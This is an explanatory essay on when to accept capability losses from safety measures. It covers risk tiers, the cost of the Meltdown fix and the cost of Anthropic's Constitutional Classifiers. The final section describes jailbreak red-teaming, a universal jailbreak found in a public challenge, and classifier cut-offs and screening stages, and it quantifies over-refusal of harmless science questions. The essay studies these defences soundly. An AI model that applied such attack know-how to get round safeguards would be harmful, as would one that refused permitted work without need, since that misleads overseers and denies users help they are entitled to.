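# Accepting capability losses for AI safety only in the highest-stakes deployments

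## Paying for a safeguard only where failure would be worst

Many measures that make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer also make it less useful, because the system answers fewer questions, works more slowly, or reaches its users months later. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on where people use the system. A safeguard that reduces a system's usefulness by a tenth but makes serious errors much rarer is probably worth using in the controls of a power station, where one serious error could injure workers or cut off a city's electricity. In an app that suggests recipes, errors mostly lead to a bad meal, so users would lose a tenth of the app's usefulness for very little benefit.

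The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. It classes AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water as high-risk because, according to the European Commission, their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. The Act introduces no rules for systems such as spam filters and AI-enabled video games, a group that the Commission says includes the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU.

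### Safeguards, costs and tiers

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a system, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a rule that a human must approve each action. The *capability loss* from a safeguard is what it takes away: task performance, functions, speed, computing resources or time to release. Machine-learning researchers call one part of this loss the "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general performance that a model loses when its developers fine-tune it (train it further) on safety data. A two-month delay before release is a capability loss but not a safety tax in that sense, because it doesn't change the model's test scores.

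The same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) assesses the risk of each deployment, meaning the use of a system for a specific decision. It measures that risk by the weight the system's output carries relative to other evidence and by the consequences of a wrong decision. The second measure covers how severe and how probable the harm would be, and whether anyone would catch the error in time. The output of a model that summarises maintenance logs carries little weight if the engineer who reads the summaries also reads the gauges. If the same model controls a valve and nobody checks it, its output alone determines what the valve does. A *high-stakes deployment* is a use in which one failure or one misuse could cause very large or irreversible harm.

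A *tier* is a class of deployments that must carry the same safeguards, and a *threshold* is the stated condition that moves a deployment or a model into a stricter tier. The condition can be a fact about the use (the system controls equipment that can injure people) or a test result (the model can break into a defended network unaided). *Tier erosion* is a weakening of protection over time, which happens when somebody moves the threshold, when systems escape it, or when safeguards inside the tier lapse. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes two ways systems escape the threshold. Providers can break up or rebrand a high-risk system so that it no longer meets the regulatory definition, with no real drop in harm. Somebody can also build a low-risk model into a larger decision process, where its errors matter far more than when the model is used alone.

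Much of the recent experience with AI tiers concerns *language models*, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to requests. A *classifier* is a smaller automated system that screens requests or answers and flags those that may be harmful. A *fallback* sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

### Everywhere, nowhere or by tier

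A developer with a costly safeguard can apply it everywhere, apply it nowhere, or apply it by tier.

Applying a safeguard everywhere means nobody has to judge which deployments are dangerous, but it also reduces capability in every harmless use. *SafeRI* (2026) measured this loss on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that handles images and text. An always-on safety add-on raised the model's safety score from 86.56 to 89.41 but cut its average on general tests from 67.85 to 60.44, a loss of about 11 percent. A selective method, which intervened only where it recognised a danger, scored 88.88 on safety and 67.64 on the general tests. It therefore avoided most of the capability loss, with a safety score about half a point lower. The result was less favourable on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, where the selective method gained 0.71 points of safety and lost 1.47 points of general performance. *SafeRI* also selects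 moments within a model's output, whereas tiers select whole deployments, so its figures illustrate how selective safeguards can preserve capability but don't measure the effect of tiers.

A rule that requires the same safeguard on every product also gives developers a reason to choose one whose capability loss is acceptable in a recipe app, and that safeguard may be much too weak for a power station.

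Never applying the safeguard keeps all of the model's usefulness but leaves the worst harms unguarded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, judges that current techniques lower the failure rates of AI systems, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Without those techniques, failure rates would be even further from that level. Deliberate misuse makes the problem harder, because a skill that helps one user cure a disease can help another synthesise one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who cannot give different users different access must either release the model and risk misuse or withhold it and forfeit the benefits.

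Tiers offer a way out of that choice, and economists studied them long before AI developers did, mostly in rules that are more lenient on small firms. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modelled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others, with paperwork for both sides. When larger firms can comply more cheaply for their size, tiered rules can, under certain circumstances, leave some parties better off than a uniform rule would and nobody worse off. This result concerns tiers based on firm size, and small firms are not necessarily harmless, so tiers based on stakes need a separate justification.

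Bradford (2004), writing in the *UMKC Law Review*, supplies a more general test. The usual view holds that an exemption makes sense whenever regulating the exempt group would cost more than it achieves. Bradford objects that the exemption itself costs money, because somebody has to define the exempt group, police its boundary and deal with firms that manoeuvre to get inside it. Write C for the cost of regulating the group, B for the benefit of regulating it, and T for those extra costs. The exemption is efficient only if

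C > B + T.

Suppose a safeguard would cost the makers and users of recipe apps 100 a year and prevent harm worth 60. Exempting these apps would save 40 a year, before counting the cost of running the exemption. If defining a recipe app and checking that exempt products qualify costs 50 a year, the exemption loses 10 overall, and applying the safeguard to everyone is cheaper.

Part of T is technical for AI models. Roland and colleagues regard separately trained models as the gold standard, where each group of users gets a model that was never trained on the data behind the capabilities it should not have. A developer who wants five such capability profiles must train and run five models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. Roland and colleagues trained a single network with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity and other fields, which cut the training cost to a fifth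 in their five-profile setting. Their largest test model had 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the saving at commercial scale is a projection. If it holds, tiers become worthwhile in cases where separating them used to cost too much.

### Filing too low and filing too high

Sorting AI systems into risk tiers can produce two errors that a uniform policy cannot. A dangerous system may be placed too low (a *false negative*) and run without the safeguard it needed, or a harmless system may be placed too high (a *false positive*), so that its users lose capability for no benefit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that some classification is unavoidable unless every AI system receives the same regulatory treatment. A tiering scheme can therefore change the mix of the two errors but cannot eliminate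 both.

Companies have a motive to understate their systems' risk because their obligations under the AI Act grow with the assessed risk. For many listed uses, the Act also lets a provider or deployer remove its own system from the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever reading of "risk" suits them. For instance, a company can choose which event's probability to report. It could report a one-in-a-million chance of harm per conversation, even though the chance of at least one harmful conversation in a million independent ones is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. It can also estimate probability only from past frequency and collect little data, so that a harm nobody has recorded is assigned zero probability and therefore zero risk.

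Even people who classify systems honestly can rate the stakes too low if they multiply probability by severity and look only at the product. A €10 billion harm with a yearly chance of one in ten million has an expected cost of €1,000 a year, the same as a €10 nuisance that occurs a hundred times a year. Gasiola and colleagues find an implicit remedy in the AI Act that they call "severity-first". It sorts systems by how bad the harm would be and considers probability only for those above a severity threshold. This order seems right for rare and extreme harms, because nobody can measure their probability well.

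Averages can similarly hide a danger. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for companies that build AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf. It rates each agent on twelve dimensions of risk, where 3 means high. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 averages 1.17, below the 1.5 at which the medium tier begins. ARC therefore puts any agent with at least one 3 in the high-risk tier, whatever its average. A group of agents working together takes the tier of its riskiest member.

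Rules of that kind reduce false negatives but are likely to produce more false positives. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions a model should refuse, counts refusals of harmless questions as a loss for people who rely on AI for legitimate scientific work. Users quickly notice and complain when a system refuses reasonable requests, whereas a system placed in too low a tier may cause no trouble for years. Complaints therefore tend to push towards looser tiers, even where the original sorting was right.

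The danger in a low tier also doesn't stay fixed after deployments are sorted. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, shows that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. Similarly, people who want to misuse an AI model are likely to look for the product with the fewest safeguards.

### Malfunction and misuse put the restriction in different places

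Bengio and colleagues distinguish malfunctions, in which a system doesn't work as its developer or user intended, from malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Both can justify a strict tier, but the restriction affects different people in each case.

When the danger is malfunction, the restriction applies to the critical system itself. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with seven partner bodies, covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment such as dams and generators. It warns that language models may fabricate information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It still allows for AI elsewhere in the same company, describing simpler predictive models that spot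 faults early near the machinery and language models in the business offices. Keeping language models out of the plant's safety decisions takes no capability away from the public.

When the danger is misuse, developers restrict what the general public can use and give vetted users the fuller system, an arrangement known as *trusted access*. A model good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and the two groups may type identical requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded to this problem in June 2026 by giving the public Claude Fable 5, with classifiers and a fallback, and giving a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

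A power company could fall on both sides of this distinction. Its security staff might qualify for the least restricted model available, so that they can find vulnerabilities in the company's software before an attacker does. But its control room should not use language models for safety decisions at all. A single label such as "critical infrastructure, strict tier" would be wrong for one of the two, so whoever defines a tier has to specify which danger it guards against.

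The distinction also changes who benefits from the capability loss. An operator who accepts a less capable control system avoids at least part of the harm from an accident, so self-interest supports the safeguard to some degree. A member of the public who gets a restricted model loses capability to prevent crimes that somebody else would commit against a third party. The sorting errors change too. A false positive is now a biologist who cannot get help with a vaccine, and a false negative is an attacker who passes the vetting. *BioTIER* recommends that verified scientists working under institutional oversight get access to some restricted biology. It also recommends that developers remove the most dangerous class of content from training data and refuse it to virtually everyone, which would limit even trusted access.

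### The order of the tasks

The first step is to measure how much capability a safeguard sacrifices, because one that sacrifices almost none can be used everywhere, without tiers. The second is to sort deployments by the harm they could do. Process industries have long done similar sorting, grading protective functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4 by how reliably each must work. A developer or regulator can then set the threshold by deciding how much capability to give up for how much protection. Applying the safeguard may mean restricting a whole system, restricting only some requests and some users, or cutting a system off from outside networks. The safeguard needs continual maintenance because products change, users find ways around the threshold, and people who accepted the capability loss may later want to reverse it.

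## Measuring the cost: the fix for the Meltdown processor flaw

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors made since at least 2010 that let an ordinary program read the memory of the operating system and other programs. Operating-system developers could fix the flaw in software, but the fix slowed computers down. Many people measured the slowdown on many kinds of work and published the results, so the case shows in unusual detail how much performance a safeguard can take away and who loses it.

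### How Meltdown read protected memory

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and can access all of a computer's memory, while an ordinary program should access only its own. *KAISER*, a 2017 article on the fix from the news site LWN, explains that Linux kept the kernel's memory in the address map of every running program. Programs call the kernel constantly, and sharing one map makes those calls fast. Linux marked the kernel's part of the map so that the processor would refuse ordinary programs access to it.

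Modern processors don't wait for one instruction to finish before starting the next. They run later instructions in advance and throw away the results if those instructions turn out not to have been allowed. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed that the discarded work leaves a trace from which an attacker can recover the protected data:

1. The attacker's program asks for one byte of kernel memory. The processor will refuse, but the refusal takes a moment to come into effect.
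2. In that moment the processor loads the byte anyway and runs the next instruction, which uses the byte's value (0 to 255) to choose one of 256 pages in the attacker's own memory.
3. The processor detects the violation and discards both results. The chosen page stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
4. The program times a read from each of the 256 pages. One read is much faster than the others, and the number of that page is the secret byte.

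Lipp and colleagues first tested the principle with a known value, 84, and only page 84 loaded quickly. The full attack copied memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, fast enough to copy 16 gigabytes in about nine hours. It needed no software bug or special permissions. On some shared cloud servers, one customer could use it to read another's data.

### Two memory maps instead of one

The fix is *kernel page-table isolation (KPTI)*. Page tables map a program's addresses to places in physical memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*, the kernel keeps two sets of them. The processor uses the full set while the kernel runs. While a program runs, the processor uses a second set, which maps only the program's own memory and the few kernel entries needed to enter and leave the kernel. An attacker's program can no longer use Meltdown to read most kernel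 memory, because the second set has no entries for it.

*KASLR is Dead*, a 2017 paper by Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, had already described the design under the name KAISER. The researchers did not yet know about Meltdown. They wanted to stop attackers from finding out where the kernel sits in memory, which is a much milder problem.

KPTI slows a program each time it crosses into the kernel. A program makes a *system call* when it needs the kernel to do something, such as read a file or send data over a network. With KPTI, the processor has to switch maps on the way in and again on the way out, and each switch takes roughly a hundred cycles. At 200 cycles per call, 100,000 calls a second use 20 million cycles, about 0.7 percent of the capacity of a 3-gigahertz core. A million calls a second use nearly 7 percent. A program that calculates for minutes without calling the kernel loses almost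 no speed.

Switching maps also slows the program afterwards. The processor keeps recent address translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). On older processors, every switch empties the TLB, so the processor has to look the translations up again in the page tables, which is slow. *Process-context identifiers* (PCID), a processor feature, avoid most of this by labeling each stored translation with the map it came from, so translations from both maps can stay in the TLB together. The switches themselves still take time. Dave Hansen, the developer who did much of the work to bring KPTI into Linux, added PCID support to the patches. Hansen (2017) wrote in *KAISER* that it made the overhead "very reasonable" for a wide variety of uses.

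### The same fix on different workloads

Gruss and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 0.28 percent and a maximum of 0.68 percent across three sets of benchmarks, run on one desktop computer with a recent Intel processor. PARSEC and SPLASH-2x, which consist mainly of heavy computation, slowed by 0.37 and 0.09 percent. The third set, a test of the PostgreSQL database called pgbench, slowed by 0.39 percent. Gruss and colleagues expected larger slowdowns on older machines, which lack some of the features their design uses.

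Linux developers who tested the later patches found much larger losses. One gave 5 percent as a good round number for a typical workload, with losses of up to 30 percent in some cases, even with PCID. In a comment on LWN's *KAISER*, sorokin (2017) objected to the 5 percent figure, pointing out that small slowdowns from separate changes can add up over time.

Freund (2018), in *heads up*, warned PostgreSQL's developers on 2 January 2018, shortly before the details of Meltdown became public. He ran pgbench with 16 simultaneous read-only clients. The database handled 236,630 transactions a second without KPTI and 220,791 with it, a loss of 7 percent. When he switched PCID off, the loss was 16 percent. He then tried something closer to the worst case, a query so trivial that the database did little except communicate with its clients, and lost 17 percent with PCID and 23 percent without. He expected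 real applications to slow down somewhat less, because his clients ran on the same machine as the database and avoided network delays.

Freund's 7 percent and the 0.39 percent of Gruss and colleagues differ even though both come from the same benchmark program, pgbench, on the same generation of Intel processor. Gruss and colleagues tested a prototype, but the difference in settings probably mattered more. In their test, pgbench took about 3 minutes and 22 seconds whether it ran on one, two or four processor cores. This suggests that something other than the processor, perhaps the disk, limited its speed, in which case extra work for the processor would barely change the running time.

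In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018), Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, showed how to predict the performance loss on a given server. He wrote a small test program that made system calls at a rate he could set, from a few thousand to more than a million a second, and could also read through a set amount of memory between calls. He ran it with and without KPTI and plotted the loss against the call rate. An engineer can then count a server's system calls per second on each processor, estimate how much memory its software uses frequently, check whether the machine has PCID, and read the expected loss off the curve.

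The losses in his tests ran from 1 percent to over 800 percent. The highest came from a program that did almost nothing but make system calls, on a system without PCID, where the processor spent half its cycles looking up addresses. At a more ordinary 5,000 calls a second per processor and 100 megabytes of frequently used memory, the loss was about 2.1 percent without PCID and 0.5 percent with it. Adding *huge pages*, a setting that lets one map entry cover far more memory, turned the loss into a gain of 3 percent. That gain shouldn't count as a reduction in the loss from KPTI, because the operator could have turned on huge pages without KPTI and had an even faster system.

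Gregg checked his curves against real software. For a MySQL database making 75,000 system calls a second per processor, he predicted a loss of about 4 percent and measured 5 percent. His largest error was for an application under a stress test. The curve implied a loss of less than 12 percent, but he measured 25 percent, probably because the application relied more on stored address translations than his test program did. He expected Netflix's cloud systems to lose between 0.1 and 6 percent, and less than 2 percent after tuning. These forecasts were for one company's mix of services, many of which make fewer than 10,000 system calls a second per processor.

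An average over such a mix can look harmless even when some users lose a great deal. If a company has 95 servers that do calculations and lose 0.3 percent of their performance each, and five database servers that lose 17 percent each, the average loss is 1.1 percent. A manager who saw only that figure would conclude that the fix barely slows the servers. But the people who run the databases would need about a fifth more machines to do the same work, and they have the strongest reason to switch the fix off. A useful measurement therefore gives the loss for each kind of workload separately, along with the settings and hardware.

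### How newer processors changed the cost

The slowdown from the fix also depends on when it is measured. For his 2022 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens tested five Intel and three AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. He ran Linux with its default protections against Meltdown and related attacks, then disabled them one after another to see how much each contributed to the slowdown.

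On a benchmark that stresses the operating system, the protections together slowed the older Intel processors by over 30 percent and the newest by under 3 percent. KPTI alone slowed the two oldest Intel models by about 10 percent. On those models, swapping the page tables took about 200 cycles, while the instruction that enters the kernel took fewer than 50. The other six processors don't have the Meltdown flaw, so they don't need KPTI and lose no performance to it. Most of the improvement came from engineers removing some of the flaws from the hardware, which let newer processors skip the slow software fixes.

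Browsers did not benefit in the same way from newer processors. On a test of JavaScript, the language that web pages run, the loss stayed between 15 and 25 percent across the generations, because even the newest processors remained open to the attacks that browsers have to guard against. Programs that only compute lost almost nothing on any processor. A single figure for the slowdown from processor security would have been wrong for all of these groups. A figure from 2018 would have been badly out of date for a database on a 2021 server, but still about right for a company that kept its old servers.

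### On by default, with opt-outs

Linux developers turned KPTI on by default for every processor with the Meltdown flaw, whether or not the machine was a critical system. When the kernel starts on a processor without the flaw, it leaves KPTI off. The default therefore depends on a fact about the hardware that software can check, and nobody has to judge how much harm a leak from a particular machine would do.

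An administrator who judges the stakes to be low can switch KPTI off for a whole machine by adding "nopti" to its start-up settings. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, advises in Ubuntu's *Spectre and Meltdown* that systems which run no untrusted code may benefit from disabling some or all of the protections. Meltdown only works for an attacker who can run a program on the machine, so a sealed-off computer that runs a company's own simulations is at much less risk than a rented cloud server. Bowen and Lupo (2020), in *The Performance Cost of Software-based Security Mitigations*, suggest more cautiously that users with demanding work could move it to a dedicated machine that holds no sensitive data and remove the protections there.

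In early 2018 some developers circulated patches that would have let an administrator switch KPTI off for individual programs instead of the whole machine. A database could then run at full speed while everything else on the server stayed protected. Alexei Starovoitov, a kernel developer, raised the idea again at a Linux conference that April. Corbet (2018) reports in *A page-table isolation update* that Hansen called a per-process switch potentially problematic, because the people who most need KPTI are often those who most want to turn it off. The most security-sensitive applications are often very performance-sensitive too. Hansen still thought it might be time to revisit the question.

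Exempting the database would also put every other program on the server at risk, while only the database's operator gets the extra speed. The kernel's map covers all of the machine's physical memory, so an attacker who took over the exempt program could read the secrets of every program on the machine. The case for an exemption is strongest where the database has the machine to itself, and there the existing whole-machine switch is already enough. Linux kernel documentation still lists turning KPTI on and off while the machine is running as possible future work.

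Hansen's remark applies to opt-outs in general. If users can decide whether to keep a safeguard, they will base the decision on how much performance they lose, and those who lose a lot may still have high-stakes deployments.

In the same conference discussion, developers disagreed even about the hardware threshold. Those focused on performance wanted KPTI off wherever the processor didn't have the flaw, while those focused on security preferred to leave it on indefinitely, because separating the kernel's memory from the programs' also protects against undiscovered attacks.

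### Choosing protections by who could attack

By 2025 researchers had found well over a dozen related processor flaws. Many had their own switches for turning protections on or off, and few administrators could tell which switches mattered to them. David Kaplan, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, proposed sorting the protections by how a machine is used. He reasoned in *Attack vector controls (part 2)* that people who don't know the details of the flaws probably do know what their system is for. His controls became part of Linux 6.17 in 2025.

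The Linux kernel document *Attack Vector Controls* describes five routes of attack. Some involve *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, as customers' systems do in a cloud data centre.

| Route | The attack | When an administrator can consider switching the protection off |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program steals data from the kernel | The machine runs no untrusted programs |
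| User-to-user | A program steals data from another program | The machine runs no untrusted programs |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine steals data from the system that hosts it | The machine hosts no untrusted virtual machines |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine steals data from another one | The machine hosts no untrusted virtual machines, or only one virtual machine |
| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine spies on work that shares its processor core | The system keeps untrusted work from sharing a core with other work |

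Meltdown belongs to the user-to-kernel route, so an administrator who turns off protection for that route also turns off KPTI, unless a separate setting keeps it on. Kaplan's patches did not change the defaults. The first four routes are protected by default (the two for virtual machines only if the kernel can host them). The fifth is partly protected, because full protection can require giving up core sharing, which slows the machine considerably. When researchers find a new flaw, developers add its fix to the routes it affects, and an administrator's earlier choices apply to it automatically.

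Blocking one route can depend on blocking another. An administrator might switch off user-to-kernel protection and keep user-to-user protection, believing that the programs on the machine still can't read each other's data. But they can do so through the kernel, whose map includes all of their memory. Full protection between virtual machines likewise requires protection of the host. A scheme that lets people pick safeguards by threat has to include warnings about such dependencies, and here the warning is in the manual, where an administrator in a hurry may miss it.

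### Two defaults that developers relaxed

Most people never change a default, so a change to the default matters more than any opt-out. Since 2018, Linux developers and Canonical have each relaxed a default protection against Spectre, a family of attacks that was disclosed alongside Meltdown and that KPTI does not stop. Spectre attacks trick the processor into running the wrong instructions in advance.

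The Linux case involves programs that use *seccomp*, which lets a program give up most of its system calls so that an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. Web browsers use it to contain hostile web pages. In May 2018, *x86/speculation* (Cook, 2018) turned on one Spectre protection for every seccomp program that didn't opt out. This protection stops the processor from reading memory before it has finished earlier writes. Behrens later found that it could slow one benchmark by as much as 34 percent. A second protection, which keeps a program from interfering with the processor's predictions for another program on the same core, also applied to seccomp programs by default.

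Arcangeli (2020), in *x86*, proposed applying both protections only to programs that ask for them. He argued that the second had become "window dressing" because researchers had since found another attack that works between programs on a shared core. Stopping that attack requires programs to stop sharing cores, which also makes the second protection unnecessary. The first protection mainly helps programs that generate code as they run, and its most obvious beneficiary, the Java system OpenJDK, didn't use seccomp and had declined to request the protection. Meanwhile, the default slowed down programs whose developers had taken care to contain them.

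Arcangeli also argued that the default made cloud computing less safe. It caused virtual machines to use a processor control in a way that slowed them permanently, so most cloud providers hid the control from their customers. This also removed the customers' access to a more useful protection that relies on the same control. If he was right, a safeguard that slowed machines too much had led providers to remove a better one.

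Kees Cook, who had written the 2018 default, approved the change and submitted it a year later in *seccomp updates for v5.16-rc1* (2021). In his message, preserved in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'*, he also argued that system owners had had enough time to adjust their own defences. Linux 5.16 came out with the new default in January 2022.

Not everyone had adjusted to the change. Firefox had received the memory-reading protection automatically because it uses seccomp, and Behrens noted that its releases did not yet request it themselves. In October 2022, Cascardo (2022), a Canonical developer, objected in *NACK* to bringing the change into Ubuntu's long-term versions, which companies run for years. He wanted the people responsible for two Ubuntu tools, snapd and LXD, to check the consequences first. Contributors to Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, wrote in the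 forum thread *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed* that they would keep the strictest setting for the whole system and accept the slowdown.

In 2025, Canonical made a narrower relaxation of its own by removing the Spectre protections built into Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculation. This made such calculations up to 20 percent faster. According to PC Gamer, the change affects only Linux programs that use the OpenCL or Level Zero programming interfaces, so it makes no difference to most games. Canonical's and Intel's security teams agreed that the protections "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff" (Schneier on Security, *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, 2025), because the kernel already guards against Spectre and the runtime warns anyone who uses a modified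 kernel without those patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed. Intel was already shipping its own version without the protections (Wccftech, *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance*).

Canonical's case for relaxing protection is stronger than the case for the Linux change. If the kernel's protection works, the one Canonical removed was a duplicate, and users lose little safety for the added speed. The Linux change relied partly on the old protection being weak and partly on each program's developers requesting the protection they needed, which Firefox shows they may not do.

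No publicly reported attack appears to have exploited either change. In 2025, before Ubuntu's change took effect, Wccftech wrote that nobody had reported such attacks on Intel's integrated graphics processors. This is reassuring but weak evidence because, as Bowen and Lupo point out, attackers can use these techniques to take sensitive data without detection. Even if someone discovers that a password was stolen, the theft doesn't show which flaw exposed it. The gain in speed is visible in the first benchmark, and it creates pressure for looser defaults, much as users' complaints create pressure for looser tiers.

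## Measuring the cost: safeguards on AI models

KPTI made computers slower, but they could still do everything they had done before. A safeguard on an AI model can also make its answers worse, block harmless requests or remove a function. These losses are measured in different units, and a safeguard that causes a small loss on one measure can cause a large loss on another.

### Five losses to measure

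| Loss | How to measure it | How a test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Scores on the same tasks with and without the safeguard | The tasks are so easy that a weakened model still passes |
| Extra computation | Processing cost per request, as a percentage of the model's own cost | The test requests are much shorter or longer than real ones |
| Delay | Time until an answer begins and until it ends | An average hides long waits on the few requests that get a second check |
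| Harmless requests blocked | Share of harmless requests refused, minus the share refused without the safeguard | Few test requests come from the fields that the safeguard covers |
| Functions removed | A list of what users can no longer do | No test covers the missing function |

Researchers call such losses the *alignment tax*, with "alignment" meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022 Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, the effort and money spent on alignment, and the delay before release.

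Many later papers measure only lost performance, the part also called the safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts the test score after safety training from the score before it. This method misses the effect of a separate filter that leaves the model unchanged but refuses one request in ten. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes how hard a technique is to implement, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing training process.

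### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of the drawbacks of its *Constitutional Classifiers*, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic had a language model write many examples of both and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier screens the user's request, and another screens the answer as the model writes it.

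The classifiers are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic worries most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

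The researchers then trained smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, using many more examples of harmless content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase in refusals amounted to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant.

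The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the prototype, not on the later version that has the low costs. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers meant to block help with chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the task, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Participants learned from an automatic grader when they had succeeded, which made the test easier than a real attack in that respect.

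Developers partly choose the refusal rate. A classifier scores each text, and developers set the score at which the system blocks it. A lower cut-off blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then picked the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within those limits. The 4.4 percent therefore means little without the refusal rate at the same setting.

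They also had to balance safety against delay. Checking only complete answers would make every user wait, so their classifier checks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. This lets some harmful text through before the classifier stops the answer. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it stopped 117 answers too late.

As with KPTI, some users are affected much more than the average. Of 1,000 chat requests related to chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4 percent in addition to those the model itself refused, about nine times the increase across all traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A research chemist might find the model too unreliable to use, even though a user who asks for recipes would hardly notice the classifiers.

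### A cheap check before a costly one

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. Testers found serious vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate, but the new classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the old pair.

The researchers reduced this cost by splitting the screening into two stages. The first uses a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe screens all traffic. If its score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. The average cost per exchange is

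cost of the first check + share of exchanges flagged × cost of the second check.

In an intermediate version, the first check was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second check and flagged about 10 percent of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the amount needed to run the second check on all traffic. A probe uses far less compute than even a small language model. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The final version used a probe as the first check and flagged 5.5 percent of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055. That is about an eighth of the intermediate version's compute, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

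The first check, a probe, can wrongly flag many exchanges without users noticing, because the second check decides which of them to refuse. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the second check and the system refused 5. If the probe had decided alone at the same setting, it would have refused all 550. The probe has to flag generously because the second check cannot catch an attack that the probe misses.

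### Why the published figures differ

Cunningham and colleagues give these results for the four designs they tested:

| Design | Computation (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
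| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the final version, reports roughly 1 percent extra computation, while the table lists 3.5 percent. The 1 percent is relative to the computation used to run the guarded model, and the 3.5 percent is relative to the computation used by the older classifiers. If the older classifiers added 23.7 percent to the model's computation, as in 2025, then 3.5 percent of that is about 0.8 percent. This matches the 1 percent only approximately, because the 1 percent applies to Claude Opus 4.0 and the 23.7 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction uses a third baseline, the compute-intensive single classifier.

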